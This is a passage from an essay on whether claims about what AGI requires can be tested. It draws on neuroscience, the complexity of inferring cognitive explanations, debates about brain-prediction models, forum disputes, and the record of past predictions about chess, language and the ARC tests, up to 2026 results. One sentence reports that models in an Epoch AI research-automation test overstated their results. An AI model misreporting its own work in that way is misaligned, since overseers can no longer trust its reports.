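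New tools for measuring the brain did better, though often by a different method than their advocates had proposed. Turning discoveries into treatments is still hard. Mineault also finds that most of neuroscience's analysis tools have changed little, which suggests that Jonas and Kording's criticism still applies to much of the field.

Jain and Lichtman (2026) expect AI to change this, partly by helping to redefine "understanding" the brain in terms of function. If understanding comes to mean predicting what a circuit does, neuroscientists may soon understand a lot. But an engineer who wants to use the brain's method would still need an explanation simple enough to build from.

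### Which requirement claims this knowledge could support

Some arguments from brain damage hold up despite the microprocessor study. If Space Invaders still starts after a transistor fails, the game can start without that transistor, and one can know this without understanding the chip. The mistake is to infer that a transistor's function is to run Donkey Kong because Donkey Kong fails without it. The evidence that people with severe aphasia can still reason is like the Space Invaders case, so it doesn't depend on a theory of how the language network or any other part of the brain works.

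In 1953 a surgeon removed much of the hippocampus from both sides of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy. Afterwards Molaison could form almost no lasting memories of events, but he scored above average on an intelligence test and could still learn new skills with his hands. He needed care for the rest of his life. His case supports the claims that reasoning is separable from remembering new events, and that a system without lasting memory would be unable to do many human jobs. It does not show whether an AGI should store what it learns in its weights, in files or in some other way.

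The cerebellum contains about 80% of the brain's neurons, yet in 2014 doctors in China described a 24-year-old woman born without one. She had walked and talked late and was unsteady on her feet, but she had married and had a child. Since even a person can manage much of ordinary life without most of the usual number of neurons, it would be rash to claim that a machine needs an equivalent of every large part of the brain.

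To support a claim about a specific algorithm, neuroscientists would have to identify the algorithm in the brain, then show that people's general intelligence depends on it and not on something that usually accompanies it. They are still working on the first step, and disagree about why a mouse's neurons respond when the virtual corridor it is running through freezes. Until they know what the cortex computes, nobody can properly check Byrnes's claim that AI lacks the cortex's algorithm, or Millidge's claim that machine learning has already found much of it.

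## Whether theories of cognitive architecture can be tested

Byrnes thinks the cortex runs one general learning algorithm, while Marcus thinks the mind has much more innate structure. Researchers can't directly observe which of them is right, so they have to work out what each theory implies about things they can observe, such as how people behave, how their brains respond or which machines succeed.

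### Inferring a mind from its behaviour

Behaviour can sometimes distinguish two theories of what happens inside the head. In 1972 Guy Groen and John Parkman timed young children as they did sums such as 2 + 6. The time they took depended mainly on the smaller of the two numbers, regardless of which came first. One would expect this if the children counted up from the larger number, but not if they remembered the answers.

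Groen and Parkman had only a few simple procedures to compare. Rich, de Haan and colleagues (2021), in *How hard is cognitive science?*, ask how hard it is to find an explanation without a short list of candidates. Iris van Rooij, who later co-wrote the argument about Dr. Ingenia, was one of them. Their imaginary scientist, Dr. Conjectura, has a list *D* of pairs (*s*, *b*), where *s* is a situation and *b* is something a person did in it. The list contains no errors. Dr. Conjectura has to find a description, no longer than some limit *K*, of a function *F* such that

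$$b\in F(s)\quad\text{for every } (s,b) \text{ in } D$$

or answer "none" if no such description exists. *F*(*s*) is the set of behaviours that the explanation allows in situation *s*. *F* also has to fit the scientist's background assumptions. An economist, for example, might assume that people give every option a value and choose one that is worth at least some minimum. The problem is then to find values and minimums that fit all the choices people made. The limit *K* is there because an explanation has to fit into an article or a book.

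The goal in that version of the problem is only to find what the mind computes. Rich and colleagues prove the same results for a second version, where the goal is to find an algorithm whose steps the brain could carry out.

Without a limit on length, the problem is uncomputable, which means that no program can solve it for every list of data, however long it runs. Checking every possible description, starting with the shortest, roughly illustrates why. If one fits, the search will eventually reach it. If none fits, the search never ends, and Dr. Conjectura never learns that the answer is "none". The theorem shows that no other method avoids this difficulty in every case.

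A limit on length makes the number of descriptions finite, so a computer could in principle check them all. But a limit of 300 bits, enough for about 37 characters of text, allows about 4 × 10^90 descriptions, far too many to check. Rich and colleagues prove that the problem is intractable, meaning that no method is fast on every list of data. Their proof, like the argument about Dr. Ingenia, assumes that NP-hard problems have no fast solutions, as is commonly believed.

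Checking a proposed explanation is much easier. Dr. Conjectura works out what the explanation allows in each situation on the list and compares that with what the person did. For 1,000 observations, this takes 1,000 fairly quick calculations.

Nobody knows a similarly quick way to check the answer "none", because that means ruling out every candidate. This makes claims about what intelligence requires hard to check, since "No mind without X could behave as people do" means that no theory without X fits people's behaviour. It may be easy to show that a theory with X fits, but a theory without X might fit too.

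### What the theorems mean for working scientists

Rich and colleagues answer likely objections in an invented dialogue with Dr. Conjectura. Real data are incomplete and noisy, which they think can only make the problem harder. Finding an explanation that fits just half the data is still intractable. Committing to a framework such as ACT-R, which models thinking as rules acting on stored facts, doesn't help either, because it still leaves an astronomical number of possible explanations. The problem is intractable even for systems with few internal states and simple rules.

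They conclude that no fixed procedure can reliably produce explanations of the mind. A scientist who follows one may believe it covers all the possibilities when it covers only a tiny fraction of them. Running a fixed number of procedures side by side doesn't solve the problem either, so they recommend that the field tolerate an unlimited variety of approaches.

This is sensible advice, but the theorems are about the worst case. Any method will be slow on some lists of data, but these may not include data about people. Guerzhoy found a similar gap in the argument about Dr. Ingenia. The gap weakens this argument less, because Rich and colleagues conclude only that explaining the mind cannot be reduced to a routine. The theorems also allow for easy cases, since they apply to *some* of the languages in which a scientist might write explanations. For example, a theory with only a few adjustable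 numbers can be quick to fit.

Dr. Conjectura also has to work with a list that someone else has collected, whereas real scientists can choose their experiments. In at least one simple case, being able to choose makes the problem much easier. A finite automaton is a machine with a limited number of internal states and fixed rules for moving between them. In 1978 Mark Gold showed that finding the smallest automaton that fits a given list of data is NP-hard. In 1987 Dana Angluin showed that a learner can identify the automaton quickly if it can choose the inputs and receives a counterexample whenever its guess is wrong. Psychologists can't get counterexamples on request, but their rivals are often eager to look for them, and some rivals now design tests together.

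### Models that predict brain activity

Brain recordings provide evidence about what happens between a situation and the behaviour that follows. The Transmitter reported in November 2026 that several teams were betting tens of millions of dollars on using the method behind LLMs to model the brain. They train neural networks on vast amounts of brain data and expect them to keep improving as the data grow. Meta, Stanford University, Neuralink and others released or began building such "foundation models" of human or mouse brains in 2026. According to Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026), its model predicts how the human brain will respond to almost any sight or sound, so researchers can test theories without human subjects. Stanford's team plans to collect data for five years, but The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) notes doubts about whether the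 model is feasible or would be useful.

In *The Journal of Neuroscience*, Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault debated whether models that predict brain activity will also help explain how the brain works. They also discussed whether an explanation requires a model of the body. The Transmitter's *Breaking the jar* argues that it does, because brains evolved together with bodies. If so, a model trained on people lying still in a scanner will miss part of what their brains do.

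Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, object to an argument that they find throughout this field:

1. If a model's activity matches the brain's, the model works as the brain does.
2. This model's activity matches the brain's.
3. So this model works as the brain does.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but Guest and Martin think that nobody who considered the first premise carefully would accept it. A clockwork clock and a digital clock can show the same time, yet taking one apart reveals nothing about how the other works. Researchers instead have reason to believe the reverse, that if a model works as the brain does, its activity will match. Inferring from a match that the model works as the brain does is then the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Rain makes a street wet, but a wet street doesn't prove that it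 rained, because someone may have washed it.

They also point out that researchers apply the first premise only when it suits them. A change too small for a person to notice can make a network label a photo of a panda as a gibbon. Anyone who accepted the first premise would have to conclude that the network does not match people, but researchers usually say instead that it needs different training or an additional mechanism.

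Guest and Martin are right that a match does not prove a shared mechanism. But a wet street is still some evidence of rain, and they say themselves that they do not want to apply the rules of deduction to inductive problems. How strong the evidence is depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how probable an observation is under one hypothesis divided by how probable it is under a rival:

$$\frac{P(\text{match if the mechanism is the same})}{P(\text{match if the mechanism is different})}$$

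Large networks can fit so many kinds of data that a good match to brain recordings is often weak evidence that they share the brain's mechanism. Suppose a model with the brain's mechanism would match a set of recordings 90% of the time, and a flexible model with some other mechanism would match them 60% of the time. A match is then 1.5 times as likely if the mechanism is the same, so someone who began with a 20% belief that it was the same should raise it to 27%.

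Murphy (2026) similarly argues in *No country for old linguists* that the resemblance found between activity inside LLMs and activity in the brain's language areas can narrow down the possible mechanisms but cannot identify the right one. He is replying to Nastase and colleagues, who hold that LLMs and brains both rely on context-dependent patterns of activity shaped by statistical learning. They concede that a match does not establish a shared architecture or algorithm, yet conclude that LLMs might provide a "fully mechanistic model" of language. Murphy is right that the concession and the conclusion are hard to reconcile.

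Researchers do not understand the models either. The computer scientist Ellie Pavlick told The Brown Daily Herald (2026), "You can't explain one black box with another black box." Another article in The Transmitter argues that AI models can predict but have not learned to explain. It cites Keyon Vafa and colleagues, who trained a network on simulated planetary orbits. The network predicted the planets' positions very accurately, but when they adapted it to predict the forces on the planets, its answers did not follow Newton's law of gravity.

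Defenders of these models have two good answers. The first is that a model can learn from several animals, brain areas or tasks and then predict new neural activity. An article in The Transmitter compares this to the way chatbots use the letters and grammar that all writers share, and suggests that neural activity also has common building blocks. Finding them would be a discovery about brains, although several algorithms might use the same building blocks.

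Researchers can experiment on a model in ways that they can't on a person. Toneva (2026), in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, grants that nobody built AI models to explain the brain, but proposes treating them as biologists treat fruit flies, which they can alter and breed. Researchers can disable any part of a network, see what changes and then look for the same effect in a brain. Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations*, tested whether models of the mouse cortex could predict the effects of using light to switch neurons on or off. Generic networks that fitted ordinary recordings predicted these effects poorly, but adding some biological features, such as separate excitatory and inhibitory neurons, improved the predictions. This is a stricter test than matching ordinary recordings, because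 interventions help separate causes from correlations.

Researchers can also look for cases where the models disagree, an approach the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte discusses in the Zuckerman Institute's interview *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* (2026). On ordinary handwritten digits, networks nearly always agree with one another and with people, so researchers cannot use those images to tell which network is most like a person. In 2020 Kriegeskorte and two colleagues generated images that different networks read as different digits, then asked people which digits they saw. When two networks disagreed about an image, at most one could be right about what people would say.

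In *On Models, Prediction, and Scientific Roles Thereof*, Guest and van Rooij (2026) argue that cognitive models should not have to provide numerical predictions. A theory can be tested without them. For example, the theory that children add by counting up from the larger number predicts only that some sums will take longer than others. But a theory of cognitive architecture needs some consequence that its rivals lack, or no observation can favour it over them.

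### What building a machine can show

Engineers can test a claim that a task requires some feature by trying to build a system that performs the task without it. A single success is enough to refute the claim. For example, the simulated fly that walked realistically with a worm's wiring showed that realistic walking does not require a fly's wiring, although it revealed nothing about how flies walk.

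Failure without X is much weaker evidence, because the system may have failed for other reasons. It may have been too small, or had too little data or the wrong training, or the researchers may have tested it badly. If X is necessary, every attempt without it will fail. If X is not necessary, an attempt may still fail, with some probability *f*. The likelihood ratio in favour of the requirement after one failure is therefore

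$$\frac{1}{f}$$

When a task is so hard that 90% of attempts would fail anyway, one failure gives a ratio of only 1.1. Ten such failures give a ratio of about 2.9, or less if all ten teams made the same mistake. When there was good reason to expect success without X, so that *f* is 10%, one failure gives a ratio of 10.

Researchers can learn more from a failure by building two systems that differ only in X, with the same data and computing power. If only the system with X succeeds, most alternative explanations for the other's failure no longer apply. But the result covers only systems of that kind and size, and a larger one might succeed without X.

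People can also misread a success. The system may have learned X without anyone noticing, or benchmark contamination may have let it recall the answers. And success at one task does not show that X is unnecessary for AGI, unless the people who claimed that AGI requires X had said that this task required it.

### A dispute about whether general intelligence is all or nothing

The 2023 forum post *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* presents a theory of cognitive architecture that is very hard to test. The post argues that general intelligence is binary, meaning that a system either has a universal ability to understand new environments and plan in them or is qualitatively less capable.

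The main analogy is with Turing-completeness, the ability to run any program that a computer can run. A system that falls just short of it lacks this ability entirely. The author thinks people are similarly universal, since they can model any mathematical object with pen and paper.

The author thinks LLMs have plenty of "crystallized" intelligence but no "fluid" intelligence, the ability to create new procedures. An LLM told that "vulpnftj" equals −1 can work out 3 + vulpnftj, although it has probably never seen that variable. The author attributes this to a vast stock of ready-made procedures with slots for new details.

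The author admits this is difficult to check from outside. An LLM that plays a newly invented game well may be blending strategies from similar games. Inventing a new field of science on the spot would be definitive proof, but the author expects that any AI able to do this could already defeat humanity.

One commenter asked what the author would expect to observe if there were no such threshold. The author answered that animals would have more varied abilities, people would generalise less well, and parts of the world would be beyond human understanding. For instance, people might watch octopuses carry out successful plans and never be able to work out why they succeeded. The commenter suggested instead that people understand so much because language and culture let them build up knowledge over generations, though their basic learning abilities are the same as those of many other animals.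 The commenter added that if there is a threshold, it may be so low that simple programs passed it decades ago, and most progress since then has come from better methods and more knowledge.

The author replied that language and culture are impossible without the binary ability, so the two explanations amount to the same thing. This reply protects the theory but makes it less testable, because anything culture now enables people to do fits both accounts. The octopus example has a similar weakness, because the commenter's account also gives reason to expect that people will eventually work out how an octopus succeeds. It places no lawful process permanently beyond human understanding.

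Another commenter objected that the theory "isn't based on anything". In this commenter's view, the post cites other posts, which cite further posts, and the result is like a tower of wooden blocks that falls if one of them moves. Even with 90% confidence in each block, a tower of more than ten would probably fall. If the ten assumptions are independent and the theory needs them all, the chance that it is right is

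$$0.9^{10}\approx 0.35$$

The author answered that the theory rests on a wealth of evidence about human cognition and behaviour, but had not kept a list of studies. The author's examples were familiar facts of psychology, such as *g* and people's wish to make consistent decisions (most don't want to swing wildly between careers or potential spouses). A third person thought the objection unfair because the critic had not identified a weak assumption or explained what kind of evidence would count.

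The facts the author cites are real, so the commenter was wrong to say that the theory is based on nothing. But those facts do little to support a binary threshold, because rival theories predict them too. The commenter suggested that people may have learned from their culture that consistency is useful, which would also explain why they find being consistent so hard. And *g* describes differences between people, whereas the supposed threshold is something all people have passed.

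The same commenter proposed a much better standard. The author should find something common in machine learning that puzzles most researchers but that the author's theory predicts, and other theories should either predict it less accurately or be more complicated. The author did not offer an example, but fairly complained that people who think scaling LLMs will lead to AGI can respond to every failure by saying that another tenfold increase in scale will be enough.

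Someone else proposed measuring the fluid intelligence of LLMs, and predicted that it would be modest and would rise gradually instead of jumping from nothing to the human level. This was the most useful suggestion in the discussion, but a gradual rise would not refute the post. The author allows for a "weak" AGI whose general component contributes very little at first, so the change might be hard to see from outside. The measurement would test the theory only if the author said beforehand which results would count against it.

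The post holds that an AI either cannot contribute new research results or is an AGI that threatens humanity's existence. AI systems have since helped to find new results in mathematics, and humanity has survived. A defender of the post could reply that people did part of the work, that the results did not open a new field, or that the danger is still to come. We can't tell whether these replies would be excuses, because the post does not specify what counts as a new result or how soon the danger should appear.

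### Asking a forecaster to name a task

In another forum discussion, a forecaster doubted that LLMs were close to AGI. Someone asked the forecaster to name something LLMs would not be able to do soon, and that would make the forecaster expect AGI substantially earlier if an LLM did it within three years. The forecaster found such requests frustrating and answered that LLMs would not understand things deeply enough to find new analogies, revise an idea in response to new constraints or see what new evidence implied. However, the forecaster would not count a single example of an LLM making an analogy without more context.

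The questioner then suggested specific tasks, such as solving a mathematical problem by introducing a new definition that people find useful. The forecaster pointed out that a short program could print thousands of definitions, a few of which might be new and useful. Learning an unfamiliar concept from examples was not enough either, since the concept might be as trivial as "red and smaller than a microwave".

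The forecaster suggested a better test. Researchers would remove every mention of angular momentum from an LLM's training data but leave in ordinary momentum and rotation. After training the LLM, they would give it some examples and time to think. Correct answers to questions about angular momentum would be surprising and impressive.

Much later, another participant predicted that a reasoning model would pass a version of this test by noticing that the same quantity kept coming up in several problems involving angular momentum. The forecaster now agreed that this would not be very surprising, and decided that the original example had been confused. For instance, it was unclear whether to remove the cross product as well. Modern textbooks use it to define angular momentum, but physicists had studied angular momentum in detail before anyone formulated the cross product. Concepts develop gradually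 and overlap, so it is hard to remove just one. Byrnes's proposal to train an LLM on text without linear algebra has the same difficulty, because the researchers would have to decide whether solving two equations with two unknowns counts as linear algebra.

The forecaster deserves credit for admitting this, but a prediction cannot settle much if its author withdraws it once someone expects the opposite result.

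Another participant restated the forecaster's view more precisely, as a prediction that within three years LLMs would produce no new concept that gained substantial adoption in an existing industry or research field, for example by more than 10% of the people in it. The forecaster roughly agreed, except for cases where an LLM helped only a little, and said the real sign would be a model that produced concepts about as good as a human scientist's, at a similar rate. This version is much easier to check, though people would still have to agree on what counts as a little help.

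### What makes a requirement claim testable

To be testable, a claim about what AGI requires has to name a task with a result people can measure, such as adoption by 10% of a field. "Deep understanding" doesn't qualify, because people can disagree indefinitely about whether a system has shown it.

The prediction also needs a date, so that either side can be shown to be wrong. Without one, a success could refute the claim that LLMs will never do something, but no number of failures could refute the claim that scaling will eventually work.

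The claim that a task requires X must state its conditions, such as which systems count, what they may train on, which tools they may use and how much people may help. Most importantly, it must give a way to tell whether a system has X without relying on how well the system does the task. Otherwise, anyone who believes X is required can respond to a system's success by saying that it must have had X after all.

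Finally, rival views must not predict the same result. The argument from people's wish for consistency does not meet this condition, and a good match between a network and a brain often doesn't either.

LeCun's view that machines need a world model could be stated as a prediction that by the end of 2028, no LLM without a separately trained world model will guide a standard robot through making coffee in eight out of ten unfamiliar kitchens, but a system that has one will, with the same robot and no human help. Someone who expects LLMs to learn enough about the physical world from their ordinary training would predict that both will succeed. If both did, a separately trained world model would not be necessary for that task. If both failed, the likelihood ratio would be close to 1, so the result would provide almost no evidence for either view. The test would support LeCun only if the system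 with the world model succeeded and the LLM without one failed, and a later LLM could still overturn that result.

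## How earlier claims about what machines need have fared

Several older claims about what machines need named a task that machines have since done. The original wording of these claims matters because people often remember them as stronger than they were.

### Chess

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that any programs that could beat everyone at chess would be "programs of general intelligence" rather than programs that played only chess. He wrote that they might get bored with chess and ask to talk about poetry. He also said that he might change his mind as AI developed.

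In 1996 IBM's Deep Blue lost a match to Garry Kasparov but was already stronger than almost any other player. The computer scientist Davis, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, concluded that events had thoroughly disproved Hofstadter's prediction. Deep Blue could not determine whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one. But Davis also thought Hofstadter was right in a deeper sense, because Kasparov had won by stepping back from the game and working out where the machine was weak. Kasparov lost the rematch in 1997. Davis had allowed for that possibility, and held that a reasoner who can abstract would still be far more adaptable than one who can't. That is probably true, but it is a different claim from Hofstadter's, and no chess result could be evidence against it.

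In 1979, Hofstadter predicted which chess programs would win. He later says, in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, that Deep Blue's success reveals nothing about "how we play chess". He is right, but his comment doesn't address the prediction.

Some AI pioneers made the opposite mistake. In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Like Hofstadter, they expected a machine that was very good at chess to have many other abilities.

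### Recombining familiar parts

Anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn wrote that such abilities are "intrinsically connected", a property they called systematicity. They explained it by proposing that the mind works with structured symbols, whose parts can change places. They argued that nothing in the design of a neural network guarantees systematicity, since a network could learn one sentence without the other.

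Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 paper "Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture" accepted that a network might be systematic, that is, able to recombine familiar parts. It challenged connectionists to explain "how nature contrives to produce only systematic minds". People often misremember the paper as saying that networks can't recombine familiar parts at all.

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested a network's systematicity in 2023. They taught 25 people a made-up language from 14 examples. The word "dax" meant a red circle, "zup" meant a yellow one, and "dax fep" meant three red circles. The volunteers then had to interpret new phrases such as "zup fep", which meant three yellow circles, and did so correctly about 81% of the time. A standard transformer did about as well after training on many thousands of similar small languages, each with its own meanings. It also made some of the same mistakes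 as people. But it failed at kinds of generalisation its training had not covered, such as producing sequences longer than those it was trained on.

The experiment refutes the popular version of the 1988 claim but not the original, because the network became systematic through special training rather than through its design. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes this argument about current AI in general. But an engineer who needs a machine to recombine ideas reliably can achieve this through training as well as through design.

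In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), Lake and three other researchers had already included systematicity in a longer list of requirements. They wrote that truly human-like machines "will have to reach beyond current engineering trends" and called for causal models of the world, intuitive theories of physics and psychology, the ability to build new ideas from old parts, and learning to learn. One of their examples was DeepMind's Atari-playing program, which practised the game Frostbite for about 924 hours and performed less than a tenth as well as people who had practised for two.

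In 2021 a program called EfficientZero beat human testers on average across 26 Atari games, after about two hours of practice at each. It learned a model of each game and used it to plan, which supports one item on the list. The list as a whole is hard to test because Lake and his co-authors left open whether a machine would learn these ingredients or have them built in, so any success can be explained by saying that the machine learned them. It is also debatable whether today's LLMs go beyond the engineering trends of when the list was written, since the transformer first appeared in 2017.

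### What statistics can learn about language

In 1957 Noam Chomsky compared "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which is grammatical, with "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless", which is not. He argued that because presumably nobody had ever said either, any statistical model would rule out both "on identical grounds". In 2000 Fernando Pereira trained a fairly simple statistical model on newspaper text and found that it gave the grammatical sentence a probability about 200,000 times that of the other.

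Chomsky's narrower claim in the same passage, that being grammatical is different from being statistically likely, has survived. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, give an example from GPT-2, an early LLM. It assigns the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2^−49 and the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 2^−55. The first string is about 64 times as probable because its words are more common.

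To test a model's grammar, researchers compare nearly identical sentences, such as "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" and the same sentence with "is". GPT-2 gives the correct verb a higher probability in all but a few such pairs, while people produce the correct one 85% of the time. As late as 2015, Martin Everaert, Chomsky and others claimed that statistical methods could not learn certain rules for forming questions without built-in formal structures. According to Futrell and Mahowald, neural networks have since learned to link a question word to the distant gap it fills, which earlier statistical models could not do.

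In 1960, Yehoshua Bar-Hillel argued that good machine translation would require a universal encyclopedia, and called the idea of giving a machine one "utterly chimerical". To translate "The box was in the pen", for example, a machine has to know that a box fits in a child's playpen but not in a writing pen. Bar-Hillel was largely right that translation takes knowledge of the world, but wrong that a machine could never get it, because developers later gave networks such knowledge by training them on much of the text on the internet.

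In March 2023 Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull wrote in the *New York Times* that programs such as ChatGPT are "incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible" and that the predictions of machine learning "will always be superficial and dubious". They thought such a program might well take "John is too stubborn to talk to" to mean that John refuses to talk to people, but current models interpret the sentence correctly.

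Their more serious objection is that a network able to learn any language, including ones that no person could learn, explains nothing about human language. Futrell and Mahowald compare this argument to a familiar one about epicycles, the circles upon circles Ptolemy used to describe the planets' paths. Enough epicycles can fit any path, so a good fit does not explain why the planets move as they do.

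If networks learn everything equally well, fluent text is not evidence against this objection, but researchers can test whether they do. In 2024 Julie Kallini, Futrell, Mahowald and others trained small models on English and on altered versions of it, such as text with the words shuffled, and found that the models learned real English more easily. In 2025 Imry Ziv and colleagues repeated the test with more languages and more kinds of alteration, and found that in most cases the model learned the altered version just as easily. The question is still open, and about 40 pages of commentaries accompany Futrell and Mahowald's article. But an AGI only has to use language, and the dispute is mainly about how people acquire it.

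### Chollet's ARC tests

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns experience and prior knowledge into skill at new tasks. His test, ARC, uses coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle gives about three examples of a grid before and after a change, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers should not help.

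Chollet wrote that ARC "does not appear to be approachable by any existing machine learning technique", which left open whether a later one could solve it. He thought a solution might come from program synthesis, an automatic search for a program that fits the examples, and that researchers would have to build in basic human ideas about objects and space. He proposed that a machine as good at ARC as people could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations. He called these claims "highly speculative" and warned that they might fail as Newell's hopes for chess had.

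ARC stayed difficult for machines for about five years. Two people scored 97% and 98% on the private puzzles, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), while the winning program in a 2020 competition scored about 20% by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) attributes the eventual breakthrough on ARC to models that reason at length before they answer, and adds that LLMs without such reasoning still do poorly.

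The foundation has since released two more tests. ARC-AGI-2 has harder puzzles, and ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. The last column below gives the scores of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The lower figure comes from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, and the rest from ARC Prize.

| Test | Released | Early result | GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 |
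|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | About 20% (2020 competition winner) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 24% (2025 competition winner) | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Below 1% (best models) | 100% or 70.3%, depending on the setup |

The two scores on ARC-AGI-3 come from different supporting software. The standard setup keeps only the notes the model chooses to save, while the other also preserves the model's earlier reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported in July that this kind of change tripled an earlier model's score. The higher score is a fair measure of the whole system, since people also remember what they were thinking a minute ago. In September the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 99.9% and needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra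 on ARC-AGI-3*. The model wrote down the rules of each game in its own shorthand.

Both sides can claim some success. Making LLMs larger did not solve ARC, and The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* reports that Chollet sees the success of reasoning models as a fundamental change of strategy. Program synthesis also turned out to be useful. The ARC-AGI-2 agents in Frieder's *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (2026) write and test programs. But those agents run on an LLM, and people who bet on LLMs were right that developers could fix their weakness on ARC without starting again.

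High scores may still overstate what the models learned. The foundation suspects that developers trained models on huge numbers of puzzles like those in the first two tests. Google's Gemini 3, for instance, used ARC's number codes for colours in its reasoning, although its instructions mentioned neither ARC nor the codes.

*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) tested whether models could use a puzzle's rule for more than producing the answer. The models had to write a program for the rule, judge whether new examples followed it, invent an example, repair a faulty one and work backwards from an answer. On the original puzzles, five models scored 25 to 52 percentage points lower when they had to pass all five checks than when they only had to produce the answer. On 50 new puzzles, they passed all five checks 1–8% of the time.

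Part of the drop is arithmetic, since a model that passes each of five independent checks 90% of the time will pass all five only 59% of the time. The models were also older, such as GPT-5.4, and mostly on low reasoning settings, and there was no formal comparison with people. Even so, the models often contradicted a rule they had stated correctly. A person who did that would seem not to have understood the rule.

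### Claims about performance and claims about mechanism

| Who and when | The claimed requirement | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Chomsky, 1957 | More than statistics, to tell grammatical nonsense from ungrammatical | A statistical model did it in 2000 |
| Bar-Hillel, 1960 | A universal encyclopedia, to translate well | Networks acquired much of the knowledge from text |
| Hofstadter, 1979 | General intelligence, to beat anyone at chess | Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 and could only play chess |
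| Fodor and Pylyshyn, 1988 | Structured symbols, to explain why minds are systematic | A network matched people after special training in 2023, so a design that guarantees systematicity is still missing |
| Lake and colleagues, 2017 | Causal models, intuitive theories, recombination and learning to learn, to think like people | Machines have learned some of these, and the claim is open |
| Chollet, 2019 | More than the machine learning of the time, to solve ARC | Reasoning models solved it, but plain LLMs still do poorly |
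| Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull, 2023 | A sense of what is possible, to be more than superficial | Models interpret the stubborn-John sentence correctly, and tests on impossible languages disagree |

Hofstadter's claim and Chomsky's 1957 claim about the two sentences were about what machines could do, so a single machine was enough to refute each. Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim was about the mechanism that makes people systematic, so a machine that behaves systematically for some other reason does not refute it.

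A claim that survives for this reason provides little guidance about AGI, because AGI needs the human mechanism only if no other mechanism can perform the same tasks. The claim that no other mechanism can is about performance, and it has held up poorly for chess and grammar. ARC supports the critics better, because developers did have to add something to LLMs to improve their results.

### The Riemann hypothesis and everyday research

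The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, was one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge guided the approach, but Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes him as saying "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

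After this proof, it is very hard to maintain that machine learning can produce only superficial results. But the proof does not show that machine learning can do every kind of intellectual work, and two studies by Epoch AI found surprising weaknesses in more ordinary work.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, published three days before the proof, Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its staff on any task. Graded by hand against that standard, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

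In October, Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* asked models to invent an AI training method that worked as well as a recent human one they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of their ability to invent one.

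The main difference may be how easy it is to check the work. Lean can detect an invalid step at once, but no program can reliably identify which result a researcher should emphasize. The ARC Prize Foundation had argued that reasoning models can automate a field if they know enough about it and can get exact feedback on whether an answer is right. Mathematics in Lean meets both conditions, but the invention task had exact feedback too, because the models could measure how well each training method worked. The models may have lacked good ideas, enough experiments, or training on this kind of research. The scores can't distinguish these explanations, so they don't show that AGI needs a new architecture.

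The ARC-AGI-3 results are relevant to continual learning, another ability that critics say LLMs lack. In Frieder's system, the agent tests its guesses about a game in short bursts. It saves confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts in files, which it can consult after its working memory fills up. The system's weights do not change in response to the test games, yet it scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard. According to Faisal, a prize-winning paper by Alexis Fox and co-authors describes a method that gives a model a complete record of what it has seen and done, and lets it search the record with code.

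So a system can learn a new environment without changing its weights, at least if the environment is small. But people finish most of the games within minutes, and Byrnes is talking about fields that take people months or years to master. The games are evidence that a system can do more with notes than many people expected, but they do not test whether notes are enough to learn linear algebra from scratch.

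### Whether critics move the bar

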